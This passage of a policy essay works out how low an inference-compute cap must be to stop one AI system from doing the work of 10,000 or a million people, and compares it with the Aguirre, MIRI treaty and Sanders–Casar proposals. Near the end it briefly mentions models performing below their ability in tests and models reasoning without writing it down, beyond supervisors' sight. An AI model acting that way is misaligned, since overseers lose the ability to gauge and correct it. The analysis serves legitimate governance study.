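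This evidence doesn't settle whether AI organizations will be better or worse than human ones of the same size. Kim and colleagues' largest teams had four agents, and the projects with 16 or several hundred had no comparison group. Both controlled experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which are far behind today's best. Kim and colleagues cite one study of larger teams that found performance rises along an S-shaped curve as a team grows, and another that found no general pattern.

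Researchers could measure λ for AI directly by giving teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same project and the same number of tokens per agent. If the largest team made ten times as much progress as the smallest, λ would be 0.5. Measuring λ for people is much harder because few research budgets would cover hiring 1,000 programmers to repeat a project that ten had already done.

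## Choosing a limit when the conversion is uncertain

To be 95% sure that an AI system can't do the work of more than 10,000 people, lawmakers would have to cap it at about 4 × 10^15 achieved FLOP/s. Four H100s could reach that speed at their theoretical peak, but in practice it would take about 16. Aguirre's figure of 10^20 is roughly 26,000 times higher. The lower figure comes from starting with a workforce and working back to a cap, and from allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

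### From a workforce to a cap

Let N* be the largest workforce that lawmakers will tolerate in one system, counted in workers on eight-hour days, and let c be the FLOP/s that one such worker requires. A cap of C then allows C / c workers. The workforce exceeds N* if c turns out to be less than C / N*. Lawmakers who accept a chance q of that error should therefore set the cap at

C = N* × c_q

where c_q is the value that c has only a chance q of falling below. If q is 5%, c_q is the 5th percentile of c. The low percentiles matter because cheap workers are the dangerous case. The less computation each worker needs, the more of them fit under the cap.

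(Doubts about how well copies work together belong in the choice of N*. Someone who thinks 10,000 copies accomplish less than 10,000 people can tolerate more copies.)

The values for c are based on Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Its median of 7 million workers on 1.16 × 10^20 achieved FLOP/s gives 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker. The top of its 90% interval, 300 million workers, gives 4 × 10^11, with a 5% chance that c is lower. The other rows of the table assume that the uncertainty in c follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The caps are in achieved FLOP/s, and the H100 counts assume the 24% utilization implied by Epoch AI's figures.

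| Accepted chance of error | FLOP/s per worker | Cap for 10,000 workers | H100s | Cap for 1 million workers | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 690 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 69,000 |
| 20% | 2.4 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 100 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 9 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^15 | 37 | 9 × 10^17 | 3,700 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^15 | 16 | 4 × 10^17 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 8 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^14 | 3 | 8 × 10^16 | 340 |

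Going from the median to 95% confidence lowers the cap by a factor of 43. By the same arithmetic, a cap of 10^20 achieved FLOP/s has about an 85% chance of allowing more than a million workers.

A fairly ordinary system would reach the 5% row. Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and writes one token for each token that a person would think. It would write 240,000 tokens for a day's work, which takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s averaged over 24 hours, not counting the compute for reading text. The 1% row requires a worker that uses several times less compute than that. Nobody has evidence about such an extreme case, so the figure in that row comes mostly from the shape of the bell curve.

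### How much the answer depends on the estimate

Epoch AI's interval includes uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI had (the 90% interval was 800,000 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents) and how fully OpenAI used them. A regulator who writes a cap in achieved FLOP/s knows the total exactly, so neither uncertainty applies. If the inputs are independent, removing both raises the 95% cap for 10,000 workers by only about a sixth, to 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Nearly all the remaining width comes from uncertainty about how much computation a piece of work takes, which the regulator also faces.

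The narrower range from the earlier calculation, up to 3 million people's worth of work at 10^20 FLOP/s of peak capacity, gives a looser limit. It allows about 110 H100s for 10,000 workers, seven times as many as Epoch AI's interval does. But that range applies to large current models on typical servers, and an operator who wants the biggest possible workforce under a cap will look for the model that can do the job with the least compute. Epoch AI's wider interval is therefore the safer basis for a law, even if the narrower range better matches what companies do today.

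Estimates of the brain's computing power give higher caps. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for a brain that works around the clock, so matching a person who works eight hours a day takes a third of that on average.

| Basis for c | 10,000 workers | 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, median | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Tokens, 5th percentile | 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Brain, central figure | 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^20 |
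| Brain, low end of Carlsmith's range | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^18 |

A regulator who trusted the central brain figure and accepted a million workers would set a cap three times as high as Aguirre's. That cap would be risky for work that models already do, because they do much of it with far less computation than the brain figure implies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect human-level AI to need vastly more computation than the brain figure, but they are unsure enough to leave a 10% chance that it needs less than 10^16 FLOP/s. Even with their estimates, a regulator who wanted 90% confidence of staying under 10,000 workers would have to set the cap at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

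A regulator who can't decide between the token-based and brain-based conversions could give each a 50% chance of being right. For 10,000 workers at 95% confidence, this produces a cap of about 7 × 10^15 FLOP per second, less than twice the cap from the token-based conversion alone. Adding a higher estimate of the FLOP per second each worker needs doesn't loosen the limit much, as long as the regulator still takes the lower estimate seriously.

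### The costs of setting it too high or too low

A cap that allows 10,000 workers at the median estimate of c would allow 430,000 if c is at its 5th percentile. That is more than 40 times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies. Averaged over the whole distribution of c, the same cap would allow about 140,000 workers, because the rare bad cases allow so many.

A cap set for 95% confidence will usually be much lower than necessary. If the median estimate is right, 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s allows only about 230 workers, and if each worker needs as much compute as the high end of Epoch AI's interval, it allows 13. A hospital network or a team of drug researchers could easily want more.

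The harm to ordinary services depends on what counts as one system. A single conversation with a model that has 125 billion active parameters and writes 160 tokens per second uses about 4 × 10^13 useful FLOP/s, or 1% of this low cap. But one cluster serves hundreds of people at once, so it could exceed the cap if their conversations count as one system. Under the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, computations count as connected unless there is a clear reason to believe they are independent, and the burden of proof is on the operator.

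If the regulator counts the whole cluster, a 16-H100 limit outlaws most of the hardware that companies use to serve large models. A standard server with eight B200s exceeds the limit, and a GB200 rack has 11 times the allowed compute. Kimi K3's weights wouldn't fit in the memory of 16 H100s. OpenAI would have had to split the inference chips it had in late 2025 into 30,000 separate systems. Lawmakers who want a low cap therefore need a definition that treats separate users' conversations as separate systems, and a way to catch someone who opens a thousand accounts and has them work together.

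A very low cap is also hard to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) discuss this most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They think inspectors could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect serious difficulty. The 95% cap for a million workers, 1,600 H100s, is near the size they're unsure about. The cap for 10,000 workers is well below 100 chips, so inspectors might not be able to catch people who break it.

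There is a simple rule for trading the two errors against each other. Let a be the cost of a cap that is ten times too high and b the cost of one that is ten times too low, and suppose that a hundredfold error costs twice as much as a tenfold one. Raising the cap slightly adds to the cost in proportion to a if the cap is already too high, and reduces it in proportion to b if the cap is too low. The expected cost is lowest where these effects balance, which is at

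q = b / (a + b)

If the two errors are equally bad, q is 50% and the median is the right choice. If a cap that is too high is 19 times as bad as one that is too low by the same factor, q is 5%. Real harms won't be this regular, but the rule shows that using the median assumes the two errors are equally bad. Few people who worry about AI takeover would accept that assumption, because they think a takeover would be worse than losing some AI services.

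A 5% chance of exceeding N* adds a smaller chance of catastrophe, because exceeding the limit wouldn't necessarily cause one. If a workforce above the limit had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the added risk would be one in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable is a political question. Scher and colleagues argue that governments guard against other dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, objects to leaving the question to companies' own risk tolerance, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

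### Other proposals on the same scale

Several other proposals contain computing thresholds, but most of them concern training.

Scher and colleagues would require anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. This threshold happens to match the cap for 10,000 workers at 95% confidence, but they chose it differently. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own one.

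Scher and colleagues' threshold would let larger clusters keep running existing models under supervision, so it doesn't cap inference. The treaty's technical body could limit the FLOP/s of chips, but only to help inspectors tell permitted uses from prohibited ones such as large-scale training. They chose this lighter approach partly because, as of August 2025, existing AI didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They say that if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm in use, or automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. Since then, models have broken into AISI's hardest test network without help, and agents have taken on a growing share of OpenAI's research work. An agreement written now would probably need the inference controls that Scher and colleagues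 hoped to avoid.

In September 2026, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This threshold applies to training and does not limit how fast a finished model runs. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline by Sanders and Casar, gives no computing figure.

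One way to compare a training threshold with a rate cap is to calculate the FLOP per second a cluster needs to reach the threshold in 100 days, then assume its owner runs AI workers on it at that same rate.

| Rule | Achieved FLOP/s | Workers, median | Workers, 5% chance of more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's cap, if it counts achieved operations | 10^20 | 6 million | 260 million |
| Sanders and Casar's definition of advanced AI (10^25 FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^18 | 70,000 | 3 million |
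| Aguirre's reporting threshold | 10^18 | 60,000 | 2.6 million |
| Scher and colleagues' ban on training (10^24 FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^17 | 7,000 | 300,000 |
| Scher and colleagues' monitored clusters | 4 × 10^15 | 230 | 10,000 |

The two training rows are only a rough comparison. A limit on training still lets the owner move the finished model to a bigger cluster, and a model trained with less computation may not be able to do the work.

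*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, is harder to place on this scale. Aguirre describes it as more centralized, relying on categorical prohibitions and putting all frontier development in a single international body. He endorses it too but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

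### Reporting below the limit

A law can set different thresholds for reporting and for a ban. Filing a report burdens an operator much less than shutting down, so the rule for balancing errors gives a much lower threshold for reporting. With an N* of 10,000, operators might have to report any system above 4 × 10^15 achieved FLOP/s and shut it down at 1.7 × 10^17. Between those thresholds, they could keep running the system if they showed what it was doing and how many agents were working together.

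Aguirre's proposal has tiers of this kind, but they suit a larger N*. A system at his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s already has about an 85% chance of being able to do the work of more than 10,000 people. The same threshold works well for a limit of one million workers, since the chance of exceeding that limit before anyone has to report is only about 11%.

Reports would also allow the eventual cap to be less strict. If data on how much computation agents use on real jobs halved the uncertainty in c on a logarithmic scale, the 5th percentile would be 6.5 times below the median instead of 43 times. The cap for 10,000 workers could then rise from 4 × 10^15 to about 2.5 × 10^16 with no increase in risk. Companies that want a looser limit therefore have a reason to publish their token use. They also have a reason to exaggerate it, because a system that seems to need more computation per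 worker would get a higher cap. The regulator would have to check the figures for this reason.

### Revising the limit

Any fixed limit will become too loose as AI gets more efficient. If c falls threefold between revisions, the cap has to start at a third of the figure in the table to remain safe until the next revision. Regular revisions work badly if progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for training 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

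Under the draft treaty's emergency procedure, the director of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. Each member would have a veto, so either government could keep an outdated threshold in force by doing nothing. A schedule that lowered the cap every year unless both governments agreed to stop it would make the stricter limit the default. It would also be harder to get governments to accept, since they would be promising in advance to shrink systems their companies had already built.

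Setting a low limit and raising it later is easier than lowering a high one. Aguirre recommends a precautionary approach because people who have built a system at great cost will face enormous pressure to use it, and a system that has spread is very hard to withdraw. His figure doesn't follow this advice very closely, since few operators would have had to change much if they could divide their chips into separate systems.

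### Testing the model or counting its tokens

The uncertainty in c is so large partly because one cap has to cover every model. A regulator could test each model instead. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to base limits on capabilities but chose training computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This objection is much weaker for an inference cap, because the model has already been trained and can be tested.

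Suppose tests show that a model uses 10^17 useful FLOP to do an hour of human research, or 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each worker who works eight hours a day. If the regulator thinks this figure could be five times too high, the cap for 10,000 workers is about 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, nearly five times the general cap. A model that failed every dangerous task in the tests might need no cap. Because c varies so much between models and tasks, testing each model seems a better use of a regulator's time than refining a single number for all of them.

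But tests can miss a model's abilities. Operators may later find better instructions or tools for the same model, and the model may perform below its ability in a test. Scher and colleagues also warn that checking whether an existing AI is doing something dangerous is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss.

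Sanders and Casar's bill relies heavily on capabilities to define which AI it bans, so its scope can depend on a single phrase. Their outline would ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while Stan describes the bill itself as covering a system that beats people in most domains. An AI that is only as good as people would fall under the outline's definition but perhaps not the bill's. According to Roll Call, the bill also bans AI with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans. Today's chatbots can write a convincing lie on request, so a strict reading could cover nearly all of them. A limit in FLOP/s avoids disputes over capabilities, though people can still argue about precision and what counts as one system.

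Another option is to limit the number of agents. This is easy to understand, but an operator can easily evade it by running a few fast agents in place of many slow ones. A limit on tokens per second would be harder to evade. Aguirre suggests that chips could need renewed permission after a set amount of use, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. If an hour of human work takes at least 30,000 written tokens, a cap of about 28,000 tokens per second would keep a system under 10,000 workers on any hardware.

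Counting tokens would remove the uncertainty about model size and utilization but not the larger uncertainty about how many tokens a job takes. It would also encourage operators to use the most capable model they could run, since a token from a large model would count the same as one from a small model. Developers might even train models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make the models harder to supervise.

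### Arguments over crude thresholds

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* presents the usual case for regulating AI by computation. Developers have made models more capable by using more computation to train them, and further increases may bring abilities that could cause a catastrophe. This argument is about training, so it supports a cap on FLOP/s only indirectly. Running a weak model faster produces more work of the same quality. The case for a rate cap therefore has to rest on the danger of AI systems working quickly and in large numbers.

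*Beyond the threshold* argues that fixed thresholds will always become outdated because the technology keeps getting more efficient. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 FLOP of training to identify general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk. A model trained with less might become just as risky if it is better designed or computes more when it runs. The objection about better design applies to any computing limit, including Aguirre's. But the possibility of computing more at run time is a reason to add an inference cap, since a limit on training doesn't restrict computation that happens afterwards.

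Aguirre himself expects that as hardware gets faster, a fixed limit will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, eventually perhaps single chips, and that people will object to the surveillance. He also accepts that computation could become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate by risk or capability.

His defense is that regulators can measure and verify computation, which depends on the hardware. Software is easy to copy, change and send abroad, whereas AI chips are expensive and very hard to make. One company makes the machines that etch them, and another manufactures most of the chips. A manufacturer could also help with enforcement by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster even if its owner wanted to cheat. Scher and colleagues add that arms control treaties often use numbers to avoid arguments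 over wording. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although no particular danger begins just above that yield.

This is a good argument for having a number, but it does little to justify 10^20. A cap that high would not restrict most of the workforces that people worry about, so limiting them would be left to the licenses and liability rules around it. Lowering the cap to 4 × 10^17, the 95% figure for a million workers, would meaningfully limit how many agents could work together. Each system could still use about 1,600 H100s, enough to write roughly 320,000 tokens per second at the middle estimate, or to answer some 9,000 people at once at 35 tokens per second each. Large services could run many such systems side by side. The lower cap would mainly hurt companies that want more than 1,600 H100s' worth of agents working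 on one project.
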